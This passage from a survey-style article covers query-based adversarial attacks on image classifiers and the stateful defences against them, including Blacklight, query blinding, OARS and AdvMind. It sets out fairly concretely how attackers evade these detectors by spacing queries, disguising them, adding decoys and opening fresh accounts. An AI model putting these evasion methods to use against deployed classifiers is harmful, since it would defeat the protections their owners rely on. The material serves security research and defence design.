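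Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) had already observed in *Fraternal Twins* that research on attacking classifiers had focused on white-box attacks, while research on attacking digital watermarks had studied black-box attacks extensively. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues say that the focus on white-box attacks delayed defences against query attacks. That causal claim is again an inference, but here most of its steps come from the sources.

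The timing fits as well, since interest in query defences grew after many white-box defences had failed. Researchers turned to query defences partly because they looked easier to achieve. Chen and colleagues end their paper by calling for more work on black-box defences because white-box ones "have thus far proven elusive". Two of those colleagues, Carlini and Wagner, had helped to break a series of published defences the year before in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Li and colleagues open their paper by listing white-box defences and remarking that later attacks had defeated nearly all of them.

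There is some evidence against this explanation. If the worst-case argument had made all black-box defence look pointless, it should also have discouraged work on ensemble adversarial training and interest in the 2017 competition, whose attackers had no access to the defenders' parameters. It did neither. The difference may be that ensemble adversarial training produces new parameters, which anyone can test with white-box attacks, while logging queries or adding a layer of noise does not.

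### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. In its modern form, *Kerckhoffs's principle* is that security may depend on keeping a key secret, but not on keeping the design secret. Designs leak through captured equipment, former employees or patient observation, and replacing one is slow and expensive, whereas a key is short and its owner can change it quickly.

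By this standard, a defence that works only while attackers lack the model's parameters looks doubtful. Parameters make a poor secret key. An owner who suspects a leak has to retrain the network, and retraining may not help much, because adversarial examples for the old network will often fool the new one. After 2018, query defences also looked uncomfortably similar to gradient masking, since most of them hide adversarial examples instead of removing them.

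None of the defence papers discussed here reports that this put researchers off or made reviewers hostile, and the authorship of the first stateful defence suggests otherwise. Two of the three people who had done most to expose obfuscated gradients wrote it with Chen, and they openly made it depend on secrets. Their detector uses a second network, the similarity encoder, to judge whether two images look alike, and they assume that attackers know neither this encoder nor the classifier. They say the defence is no longer effective if attackers obtain the classifier's parameters.

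They then treat the encoder much as a cryptographer treats a key and calculate how fast it leaks. An attacker can open an account, send images and see when the service closes it. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. If each query after that has a probability $p$ of triggering it, the number of queries the attacker manages before losing the account carries

$$\frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{p}$$

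bits of information. With $p = 1/18$, roughly the best choice for the attacker, this comes to about 5.6 bits per account, for an average of 68 queries. Chen and colleagues expect that attackers would need thousands of fake accounts to learn enough about the encoder. Delaying the closure of an account would reveal even less, though it would also let attackers make a few more queries.

Later designers relied less on secrecy. Li and colleagues compare queries using one-way hashes, short codes that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original data. They argue that attackers who know the algorithm still can't work out which changes to an image would escape detection. Qin and colleagues tested their noise-based defence against attackers who know about it and average the results of repeated queries. Kerckhoffs's principle seems to have influenced how researchers built and tested these defences,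 but there is little sign that it delayed them.

### Customers who could also be attackers

Companies that sell predictions give their customers exactly the access that a query attacker needs. Authors give this explanation most often. Pang and colleagues say that public prediction services "spurred" research on black-box attacks. Chen and colleagues point to Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision, and to email providers, whose users can see whether a message counts as spam but can't inspect the filter. Javeri and colleagues call the usual white-box assumptions "frequently unrealistic" for models that people use through a remote interface.

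Prices and rate limits at the time made query attacks affordable and fast. Google charged 1.50 dollars per thousand queries and allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. Against a service with no defence, the most effective attack that Chen and colleagues found needed about 13,400 queries per adversarial example, which would have cost about 20 dollars and taken less than eight minutes at the maximum rate.

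The services also let defenders monitor and block attackers. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every query, knows which account sent it and can close that account, whereas a company that ships its model inside a phone app never learns what people do with it. Chen and colleagues therefore measure success by the number of accounts an attacker must open to produce one adversarial example.

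Prediction services gave researchers a reason to care about query attackers and gave owners a place to stop them, but these services were open throughout the delay, so their arrival doesn't simply explain when defences appeared. Papernot and colleagues had attacked classifiers on Amazon's and Google's platforms in 2016, three years before the first dedicated defence. In the same year, a group led by Florian Tramèr copied decision trees from another service, BigML, by querying it.

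### Spam filters and linear classifiers

Outside deep learning, researchers were studying query attacks by 2005. That year, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* criticised earlier research on attacking classifiers for the "unrealistic assumption" that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and asked instead what attackers can learn by querying it. Each change a spammer makes to a message has a cost, such as making the advertisement less readable. Lowd and Meek count a type of classifier as vulnerable if attackers can always find a message that gets through at no more than $k$ times the lowest possible cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

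They gave efficient algorithms for linear classifiers and tested them on real spam data. The toy classifier from the first section, whose margin is $2a + b - 1$, illustrates the idea. Suppose an attacker sees only labels and starts at $(0.5, 0.4)$. The label changes when the attacker lowers $a$ alone by 0.2 or $b$ alone by 0.4, so the classifier must give $a$ twice the weight of $b$. The attacker can locate each point where the label changes to within a thousandth in about ten queries, by halving the search interval each time.

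*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by the same two researchers, studies spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. In the active version of the attack, the spammer sends test messages to the filter to find out which words help. This is a query attack that uses only the filter's labels, and it was published twelve years before the Boundary Attack.

A possible defence followed soon afterwards, in 2008, when Battista Biggio and two colleagues proposed randomising the classifier for tasks such as spam filtering. As Quiring and colleagues describe the method, the owner trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their answers. An attacker then has to deal with several classifiers at once, which makes it harder to learn where the boundary lies. However, Quiring and colleagues warn that some of the defences they list were first meant for better-informed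 attackers, so Biggio's group may not have been thinking mainly of queries.

### Watermarks and their detectors

Digital watermarking is a much closer match. A watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher hides in an image, a song or a film, and a detector reports whether the pattern is there. Pirates with access to a detector can change a marked image little by little, checking after each change, until the detector no longer finds the mark. Watermarking researchers call this an *oracle attack*. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, show that it is the same optimisation problem as a query attack on a classifier:

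$$\min_t\; d(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+t) = y^*,$$

where $t$ is the change to the image, $d(t)$ its size and $y^*$ the answer the attacker wants. For a pirate, $x$ is the marked image and $y^*$ is "no watermark".

The countermeasures came early, and several resemble the deep-learning defences of 2019 to 2022. Quiring and colleagues cite an oracle attack from 1997. One of the defences they cite, from 1998, has the detector give arbitrary answers in a region around its decision boundary so that attackers can't locate the boundary precisely. By 2008, a scheme called Broken Arrows had added "snake traps", small indents in the boundary meant to catch attackers who follow it by random steps.

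Watermarking researchers had also worked out stateful defences by 2014. One counts the images that fall inside a *security margin*, a narrow strip along the boundary. Ordinary images rarely fall there, but an attacker trying to locate the boundary keeps sending images that do. Another defence looks for queries that lie along a line, and a third compares queries using a hash that gives similar images similar codes, much as Blacklight's fingerprints do.

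In 2017, Quiring and colleagues wrote that stateful analysis "has not yet been examined in adversarial machine learning", and they tested it on decision trees. They put a security margin around the trees' boundaries and ran the attack that had copied trees from BigML. The attack recovered every leaf of the undefended trees for all five datasets, using between 108 and 9,615 queries, but the detector stopped it after 9% to 20% of the leaves. The detector flagged an attack when more than 30% of queries, averaged over the leaves, fell inside the margin. Sequences of honest queries never exceeded 20%.

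The defence had a weakness that later stateful defences also had to deal with. Attackers could hide each real query among 40 random ones. This let them copy the smallest tree completely, but only 8% to 48% of the others. When they knew half of the training data and used it in place of the random queries, they copied every tree completely.

A stateful defence for classifiers existed two years before Chen and colleagues published theirs, but it protected the model from being copied. Chen and colleagues' defence was, as far as they knew, the first to use past queries to detect someone making adversarial examples. That carefully worded claim may well be right. But they name PRADA, a detector of model copying, as the closest earlier work, and their related work section does not mention watermarking. Quiring and colleagues had complained that the two communities worked without noticing each other,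 and this still seems to have been true two years later.

Some of the older countermeasures would have been hard to apply to deep learning in any case. Watermark designers can choose almost any boundary shape that still lets the detector find the mark reliably, but an image classifier's boundary has to follow the data, so there is no obvious way to add snake traps to it. Adding noise near the boundary and counting suspicious queries don't require changing its shape, and deep-learning researchers eventually arrived at both.

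The delay was therefore specific to deep learning and is weak evidence about security in general. In watermarking, a countermeasure was published about a year after the attack, which is similar to the interval between NES and stateful detection. The two fields differed mainly in what researchers worked on while they had no good defence against queries. Anyone who learns a watermark's pattern can remove it perfectly, so watermark designers had no hope of withstanding an attacker with full knowledge, and they worked on attackers who can only send queries. Neural network designers did hope to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, and until about 2018 most of them put their effort into that.

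## Detecting an attack from the history of queries

A query attacker has to query the model with many slightly different versions of one image. In the toy example, the attacker who estimated the gradient sent $(0.6, 0.3)$, $(0.61, 0.3)$ and $(0.6, 0.31)$. None of these looks suspicious alone, but a model owner who stores past queries can see that all three are nearly the same picture.

NES and the Boundary Attack both leave this trace. When attackers see only labels, NES sends even more near-copies, because by default it estimates each score from the labels of 50 images that differ by at most 0.001 per pixel value. Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

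They call this similarity an invariant of query attacks, because an adversarial example must end up close to the original image. That seems too strong, since attackers usually know the original's label and needn't send the original, and a white-box attacker sends only the finished example. The similarity comes from how attackers search, so a better search may use queries that are less similar.

### Fifty neighbours and a ban

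The 2019 detector of Chen and colleagues sits on top of an existing classifier and keeps a separate history for each account. It handles each new image in four steps:

1. The similarity encoder turns the image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored lists closest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack.
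4. The owner closes the account, and the detector clears its history.

Comparing raw pixels would be easier, but a slight shift or rotation alters many pixel values and hardly changes the picture. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to place a picture and its altered copy close together, by minimising

$$\|e_i - e_p\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|_2^2\big).$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of an image and its altered copy, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ are those of two unrelated images. The left-hand term pulls the encodings of copies together, and the right-hand term pushes those of unrelated images apart until their distance reaches $m$. Beyond that distance, the right-hand term has no effect.

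They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set if someone sent all of it in random order. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces attackers to spread their queries further apart. The gain levels off at about 50 neighbours, and a larger number would delay detection.

Against targeted attacks that used only the model's labels, Chen and colleagues' detector reported NES 6,377 times in an average of 325,200 queries, and the Boundary Attack 288 times in 14,720. Both rates are one detection per 51 queries, the most this design allows. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that a detector that compares each query with $k$ others and then starts again can flag at most one query in every $k+1$. The detector therefore recognised the unmodified attacks almost as soon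 as it had enough queries to compare. Both attacks still succeeded on every image, because the test let the attacker continue after each detection.

### Disguised queries

Chen and colleagues also attacked their own detector with a technique they call *query blinding*. Attackers alter each image before sending it, in a way that should leave the classifier's label unchanged but may stop the encoder from recognising the image. Simple alterations did badly. NES succeeded on at most 1% of images when the alteration was added noise. It succeeded on 55% with random changes in brightness, but the detector still caught it once every 51 queries.

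The best disguise came from an auto-encoder, a network that reconstructs its input. Chen and colleagues trained it to change the pixel values a lot while keeping the label. With it, NES succeeded on 76% of images and triggered 97 detections in 13,400 queries, out of a possible 263 or so. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels caught the same attack only 12 times, so the detector's encoder substantially improved detection.

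A hybrid attack that trained a substitute model on widely spaced queries triggered only 82 detections but succeeded on just 14% of images. Counting failed attempts, it uses almost 590 accounts per success. The auto-encoder attack uses about 130, assuming that failed attempts trigger as many detections as successful ones.

Attackers with a single account would have to wait for the history to expire. If the owner keeps queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections takes more than a year. If the owner keeps the last 10,000 queries, attackers can send irrelevant images to push out the queries that would expose them, which costs about 1,500 dollars per adversarial example. A customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes of the owner's storage, which Chen and colleagues priced at 14 cents a month.

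### Many accounts

These estimates depend on accounts being hard to get. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers can create fake accounts cheaply and shows that newer attacks need very few. Square Attack succeeded on 98% of CIFAR-10 images with an average of two accounts. SurFree, a random-search attack that uses only labels, succeeded on all of them with three. Of the six attacks tested, the one that needed the most accounts used 21.

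Those figures include one account and about 50 queries that the attacker used to find out what kind of defence was running. Square Attack itself therefore took fewer than 20 queries on average, and it was usually over before the detector had 50 to compare. (The task was also easier than in Chen and colleagues' tests. Square Attack sees scores, and both it and SurFree accept any wrong class.)

Li and colleagues report that the 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries and that persistent attackers succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. The low flagging rate mostly reflects the clearing of the history after each detection, rather than a failure to recognise attacks, because the detector can then flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. An attacker who can replace a closed account therefore gets answers to 50 of every 51 queries.

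### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight keeps one history for all accounts and refuses suspicious queries instead of banning anyone, so opening more accounts gains an attacker nothing. A shared history is much larger, though, and comparing a single ImageNet picture with a million stored ones pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on a six-core server. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead. For a CIFAR-10 image, it computes them like this:

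1. Round each pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255, to one of a few levels 50 apart.
2. Write the 3,072 values in a row and slide a window of 20 values along it, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. Compute a one-way hash of each window, mixed with a secret random value.
4. Sort the hashes as numbers and keep the top 50.

Hashes behave like random numbers, so the top 50 are in effect a random sample of the windows, but the same image always produces the same sample. Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint. Periodically, for example once a day, the owner deletes the stored fingerprints and changes the secret value.

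By a rough calculation, Blacklight is good at catching small probes but can fail to match two images that a person would call identical. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by 0.001 of the full range, about one value in 200 moves to a different level. Around 90% of the windows stay intact, so about 45 of the 50 hashes should match. After a shift of 0.01, only about 35% of the windows stay intact, which is too few for a match. This calculation assumes that pixel values are spread evenly over the range, and photographs with large flat areas will behave differently.

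The table gives results for five attacks. ECO is a score-based search, and HopSkipJump improves on the Boundary Attack by estimating gradients from labels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, queries flagged | CIFAR-10, queries before detection | ImageNet, queries flagged | ImageNet, queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 98.4% | 2 | 97.6% | 3 |
| NES, labels only | 98.4% | 2 | 95.2% | 6 |
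| ECO | 99.6% | 2 | 99.9% | 2 |
| HopSkipJump | 96.4% | 6 | 98.3% | 7 |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 28 | 94.9% | 48 |

Blacklight's false positive rate stayed below 0.1% on the test images. When it refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues also estimated that the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker stopped at each refusal and resumed after the daily reset.

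Their tests against disguised queries are less convincing. Blacklight detected every successful attack that used noise, shifts or rotations, but "detected" means that it flagged at least one query. Because Blacklight never closes an account, an attacker loses only one answer per flag. Feng and colleagues also used a better measure, the attacks' success rate when Blacklight refuses queries. When the queries were disguised with random shifts, rotations and zooms, Square Attack succeeded on 33% of CIFAR-10 images and the other five attacks on at most 1%. Blacklight therefore had a real advantage over attackers who disguised their queries blindly.

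Each Blacklight fingerprint takes up to 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need up to about 1.6 gigabytes. The 2019 detector needs about 500 bytes per query, but its search time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries, while Blacklight's stays nearly constant.

### Refusals as feedback

An attacker can infer from a refusal that the query was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used this to build an adaptive attack called OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling). The attacker uses early refusals to estimate how far apart queries must be, then keeps to that spacing and replaces any query that the service still refuses. The attacker doesn't have to know which defence is running. Feng and colleagues added OARS to six existing attacks and ran each on 100 images per dataset with Blacklight active.

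| Attack on Blacklight | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, with OARS | ImageNet, unmodified | ImageNet, with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Square Attack | 0% | 93% | 0% | 84% |
| SurFree | 0% | 81% | 0% | 93% |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% | 0% | 50% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 98% | 0% | 38% |

QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that samples from fewer dimensions. Blacklight still gave some protection on ImageNet against attackers who saw only labels, though the SurFree results show that it was far from reliable. Blacklight also slowed attacks. NES needed about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 1,540 with Blacklight, but the extra queries cost less than a dollar at typical prices. The largest extra cost was about 18 dollars, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

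The unmodified attacks in this comparison stopped at the first refusal, so their zero success rates are a low baseline. Replacing refused queries, without learning the spacing, was enough to raise SurFree's success rate to 79% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet. Blacklight's perfect record may therefore be partly due to attackers who handled refusals badly. In 2026, Liu and colleagues also got past Blacklight with the noisy version of DPAttack mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues had found that enough noise made attacks fail, so DPAttack presumably tolerates noise better than the attacks Li's group tried.

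Adjusting the defence helped little. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded on more than 63% of images. Combining Blacklight with PIHA, another detector based on image hashes, left attack success rates between 63% and 95%. A model's owner could hide the refusals by returning random labels, but then anyone who sent the same picture twice might get a wrong answer the second time, so an attacker could cause an error without changing the image.

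### Detection against false positives

Members of the same group studied how much detection an owner can get for a given rate of false alarms. Hooda and colleagues start with a very strict detector that rounds each of an image's $d$ values to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all of them match an earlier query. The attacker adds Gaussian noise of size β, measured in rounding steps. If $\alpha_{\mathrm{fp}}$ is the false positive rate, their argument limits the detection rate to

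$$\alpha_{\mathrm{det}} \le 1 - \Big(1 - \big(2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}) - 1\big)^d\Big)\,(1 - \alpha_{\mathrm{fp}}),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The large bracket is the chance that the noise moves at least one value to a different whole number, which is enough to escape. (The published formula has $(2 - 2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}))^d$ there, the chance that every value moves. That limit is also valid, but for images it is so close to 100% that it rules out nothing.)

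With 3,072 values and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 82% for β = 0.125 and only 7% for β = 0.15, so a slightly wider spacing can defeat a strict detector almost completely. Real detectors tolerate more differences, and Hooda and colleagues prove a second limit for detectors with an adjustable threshold. This second limit is also weak, because it has little effect until the attacker's noise is about as large as the average distance between two unrelated images.

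Their measurements are more useful. They tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images and found that catching more attack queries always meant flagging more ordinary ones. This trade-off got worse as attackers spread their queries out, and on ImageNet both detectors did poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01. Spreading queries out also makes the attack less effective, because gradients estimated from wider probes raised the classifier's loss less. Judging by the prices above, attackers can usually afford to do it anyway.

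False positives also become more common as the owner stores more images, because each stored image is another chance of an accidental match. Feng and colleagues measured Blacklight's rate of 0.2% on about a million small images, many more than in Li and colleagues' test sets. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly refuse 2,000 of them. Closing accounts would harm honest customers more than refusing single queries. If each honest query had a 0.1% chance of triggering a ban, a customer who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of losing the account. The real risk would be lower for small histories, because Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 50,000 images. A customer who uploads bursts of holiday photographs or frames from a video would probably set off either detector much more often than these tests suggest, because benchmark images are mostly unrelated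 to each other.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) adds that owners can measure this trade-off reliably only against a properly adaptive attacker. Refusing 0.2% of honest queries seemed worthwhile when attacks never succeeded, but it seems much less so when the best attack succeeds 99% of the time.

### Patterns across many queries

Blacklight judges each query by its closest match, so an attacker only has to keep every pair of queries far enough apart. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; a different Li from the first author of *Blacklight*) looks at the whole sequence instead. Its defence links each new query to the most similar earlier one and records how similar they are. During an attack, these links form a tree. A cluster of probes surrounds the current image, and when the attacker takes a step, a new cluster forms around the next image. Ordinary queries link up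 more or less at random.

A quick statistical check on similarity clears most ordinary queries, and a neural network then examines the shape of the graphs formed by the rest. To save memory, the defence keeps only suspicious graphs and resets its storage periodically. The OARS attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against this defence, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, and the false positive rate was 0.04%. The defence also processed up to 7.67 times as many queries per second as the older defences.

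This is a large improvement against OARS, but OARS learns to avoid close matches and does not disguise the shape of the tree. The other adaptive attack in the tests, query blinding, is older than OARS. Blacklight also held query blinding to a 0% success rate, except with Square Attack, but was later beaten by an attack designed for its remaining weakness. In the decision-tree experiments of Quiring and colleagues, attackers hid real queries among unrelated ones, and something similar might break up a graph. Li, Zhang and colleagues expect the structure to survive noisy data, but only an attack aimed at the graph would test that.

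*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a detector that also uses how the model's scores change over a sequence of queries. OARS still produced adversarial examples against it, but only by adding substantial noise. The paper argues that the detector's strict similarity check would force any adaptive attacker to add substantial noise too. That conclusion rests on one attack, which was three years old by then.

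Malware detection has gone through a similar cycle. In *MalProtect* (2023), query attackers evaded earlier stateful defences more than 60% of the time in most cases, but the new defence at most about 18% of the time. Without any stateful defence, they evaded detection a little over 70% of the time on average, so the earlier defences had added little protection.

### What a flagged query costs

Comparisons of attacks usually count queries as if they all cost the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that this is wrong for classifiers whose job is to catch bad content. A website that filters nude images doesn't mind another holiday photograph, but it may suspend someone who keeps uploading images that its filter recognises as nude. They propose that attackers minimise

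$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of one that the classifier labels as bad. A flag here comes from the classifier itself, with no need to store past queries.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. In six tests on ImageNet that treated the image's original class as "bad", between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. The Boundary Attack did worst, with 3,843 of its 4,555 queries flagged. RayS, a label-only attack that searches over patterns of signs, needed only 328 queries, but 244 of them were flagged.

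Attackers can get fewer queries flagged by making more queries overall. Suppose an attacker wants to locate the boundary among 1,000 evenly spaced positions between an accepted image and a flagged one. Repeatedly halving the interval takes ten queries, of which about five will be flagged. Moving step by step from the accepted side takes about 500 on average, but only the last is flagged. The slower method is better for the attacker if avoiding one flag is worth more than about 120 extra queries. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

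Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks along these lines and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. RayS needed only two to three times as many unflagged queries to cut flagged ones by more than half. Under an ℓ2 budget, HopSkipJump needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries to cut flagged ones by about a third. Counting flagged queries instead of all queries can also change how attacks rank. Their version of an attack called OPT triggered fewer flags than HopSkipJump, although HopSkipJump made fewer queries overall.

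The same formula can compare the stateful defences if $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the price of what the attacker loses when a query is flagged. Suppose a query costs 0.15 cents and a new account costs one dollar. Against the 2019 detector, the auto-encoder attack costs about 117 dollars per adversarial example, nearly all of it for accounts, while Square Attack costs about 2.10 dollars. Blacklight only refuses to answer, so the 1,540 queries of NES with OARS cost 2.31 dollars. If accounts cost 100 dollars each, Square Attack would cost about 200 dollars against the older detector, but the price against Blacklight would stay the same. An owner who can make accounts expensive, for instance by checking identities, may therefore do better to ban accounts than to refuse queries, provided that the false positive rate is low enough to make bans acceptable.

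Filters for bad content could also combine the classifier's flags with those of a stateful detector. An attacker who approaches the boundary in small steps to avoid the classifier's flags sends hundreds of nearly identical images, which a stateful detector is designed to catch. Taking larger steps to escape the detector makes it harder to stop just short of the boundary. Avoiding both kinds of flag should be harder than avoiding either alone, though how much harder would depend on the attack.

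## Inferring the attacker's target with AdvMind

A stateful detector can alert a model's owner that someone is probably building an adversarial example, but it doesn't identify which wrong answer the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, that answer may be worth knowing. If someone is altering a photograph to pass as another person in a face-recognition system, the owner could warn the person being impersonated or ask for a second proof of identity. Pang and colleagues give this example, along with fraudulent insurance claims and fake news that imitates a legitimate source. Their system, AdvMind, tries to infer the target class after an attack is detected and before it succeeds.

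Attacks like NES send a cluster of queries around each successive image, and AdvMind uses these clusters to infer the attacker's target. The model's owner has its parameters, so they can work out which class each step from one cluster to the next favours.

### Finding the centre of each batch

AdvMind first sorts the queries into batches, one for each step of the attack. In the experiments, a query typically differed from the current image by 0.001 per pixel value, while a step changed each value by 0.01. On CIFAR-10, two queries from the same batch are therefore about 0.08 apart in ℓ2 distance, and two from neighbouring batches are about 0.56 apart.

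An attacker could make the batches harder to tell apart by taking smaller steps or by probing further out. Pang and colleagues argue that this would hurt the attack badly, because an upper bound on its error becomes ten times larger when steps and probes are the same size. Their formula supports this for smaller steps, since shrinking them to 0.001 multiplies the bound by ten, but widening the probes to 0.01 raises it by less than 0.01%. Hooda and colleagues found, however, that wider probes do give worse gradient estimates in practice.

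Next, AdvMind estimates the point that each batch surrounds. The mean would do if every query were a real probe, but an attacker can mix in decoys to drag it away. AdvMind therefore starts from the median $\tilde{x}^{(0)}$ of the $n$ queries and corrects it once:

$$\tilde{x} = \tilde{x}^{(0)} + \frac{\mathrm{MAD}}{0.4132}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi\!\left(\frac{x_i-\tilde{x}^{(0)}}{\mathrm{MAD}}\right), \qquad \psi(z)=\frac{e^z-1}{e^z+1}.$$

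MAD is the median distance of the queries from their median, computed separately for each pixel value. Because ψ never exceeds 1, a decoy's effect on the estimate is limited, however far away the decoy is. Suppose five probes have the values 0.598, 0.599, 0.600, 0.601 and 0.602 for one pixel, and two decoys have the value 0.9. The mean of all seven is 0.686, but AdvMind's estimate is about 0.602.

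This protection assumes that fewer than half of the queries are decoys. In the worst case, the starting median is off by about a third of a probe's typical size with 20% decoys and by almost the full size with 40%, and with 50% the error has no limit. The experiments nevertheless used 50% by default, so their good results depend on decoys that were not the worst possible. An attacker could send worse ones, for example a second cloud of queries that is as tight as the real one and gradually moves towards another class.

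### Which class the steps favour

Subtracting one centre from the next gives the direction of the attacker's step, $d$. For every class $c$, AdvMind also computes $g_c$, the direction in which that class's score rises fastest, and compares the two by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \frac{d\cdot g_c}{\|d\|\,\|g_c\|}.$$

Suppose the toy image $(0.6, 0.3)$ could be misclassified as "bus" or "dog", where the score for "bus" rises fastest in the direction $(-2,-1)$ and the score for "dog" in the direction $(-1,2)$. The owner sees the centre move to $(0.59, 0.29)$. The cosine between this move and each class's direction is 0.95 for "bus" and −0.32 for "dog", which a softmax turns into probabilities of 78% and 22%. AdvMind multiplies the probabilities from successive steps and rescales the products to add up to one, so a second step in the same direction raises "bus" to 93%.

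The printed algorithm needs two corrections before it does this. It uses the gradient of the attacker's loss, which points the opposite way from $g_c$, and it omits the rescaling. Without rescaling, no class could reach the default confidence threshold of 0.6, because a softmax of cosines over ten classes gives at most about 0.45 and further multiplication only lowers it. The code that Pang and colleagues released presumably handles both points differently.

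### Answers that draw out the target

Passive observation fails when two classes have similar gradients. If "dog" rose fastest in the direction $(-1,-2)$ instead, attackers aiming for either class would lower both pixels by 0.01, and the cosines would be equal. Noise in the attacker's gradient estimate makes the step even harder to interpret.

Pang and colleagues' remedy, *proactive solicitation*, is to change the answers. Instead of the true scores for a query $x_i$, the service returns a linear approximation around the estimated centre:

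$$\hat{f}(x_i) = f(\tilde{x}) + G\,(x_i-\tilde{x}), \qquad G = (1-\mu)\,g(\tilde{x}) + \mu M.$$

The rows of $g$ are the true gradients of the classes, and the rows of $M$ are artificial gradients at right angles to each other. With μ = 0, the attacker would get an unusually accurate estimate of the true gradient, because a linear answer has no curvature to distort the estimate. A larger μ separates the classes more.

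In AdvMind's example of $M$, each class gets its own set of pixel values. With ten classes, the first class gets the values numbered 1, 11, 21 and so on, the second gets 2, 12, 22 and so on, and brightening a class's own values appears to raise its score. An attacker who trusts the answers will brighten the target's values, so the owner can identify the target by seeing which set became brighter. In the tied toy example, with μ = 0.7, an attacker aiming for "bus" now raises $a$ and lowers $b$, while one aiming for "dog" does the reverse. The step towards "bus" also slightly lowers the true score for "bus", so the false gradient hinders the attack as well as exposing it.

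The toy needs a large μ because its slopes are steep. Real networks usually have much smaller slopes per pixel value, and Pang and colleagues used 0.1 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.3 on the others. With $M$ as printed and μ = 0.1, the artificial part changes a CIFAR-10 score by only about 0.002 for a typical probe. That is too little to matter to most customers, but it is comparable to the differences a gradient-estimation attack measures. Pang and colleagues still advise keeping μ small, because attackers who notice that the answers don't help may stop using them.

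The approximation only makes sense for queries that surround a common centre. An honest customer's photographs are unrelated, so a straight line drawn through their average would give absurd scores. The owner would have to use solicitation only on accounts already under suspicion, and Pang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy with solicitation switched on. The service also has to answer the first probes of a batch before it has seen enough of them to locate the centre, unless the attacker submits the whole batch at once.

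### A race of ten steps

Pang and colleagues tested AdvMind on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small images in 100 classes), photographs of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, and faces of 50 people. The attackers used NES, ZO-signSGD or HessAware, which also estimates the curvature of the loss and was too demanding to run on the larger lesion and face images. Each attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and lasted ten steps of 100 queries each. In the adaptive versions, half the queries were decoys.

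The researchers scored each attack as a win for AdvMind if it correctly identified the target before the attacker found an adversarial example, a win for the attacker if the example came first, and a draw otherwise.

The basic version of AdvMind, with plain means and honest answers, won about half of the races on the CIFAR datasets and 90% on the lesions and faces. Decoys lowered these rates by about 10 and 30 percentage points respectively. In most settings, the full version, with the robust mean and solicitation, identified the target in about 75% of adaptive attacks by the third batch. This is an impressive result for the attacks tested, because three batches show the owner only two steps and random guessing would be right 11% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. However, there was no outside method to compare it with. An owner could just watch which wrong class's score rises most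 from one centre to the next, and it would be useful to know how much AdvMind improves on this.

More queries per step helped both the attacker and AdvMind. On CIFAR-10, raising the number from 20 to 200 increased the attack's success rate from about 10% to 40%, and AdvMind's from about 70% to nearly 100%.

The abstract also states that AdvMind raises the cost of adaptive attacks by over 60%, but the experiments don't measure this. The figure is similar to the 67% more queries an attacker would need to keep the same number of real ones if 40% of the queries were decoys. At Clarifai's old price, that increase would raise the cost of a median targeted NES attack on ImageNet from about 28 to 46 dollars, which is unlikely to deter anyone with a serious motive.

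### Wins that don't stop the attack

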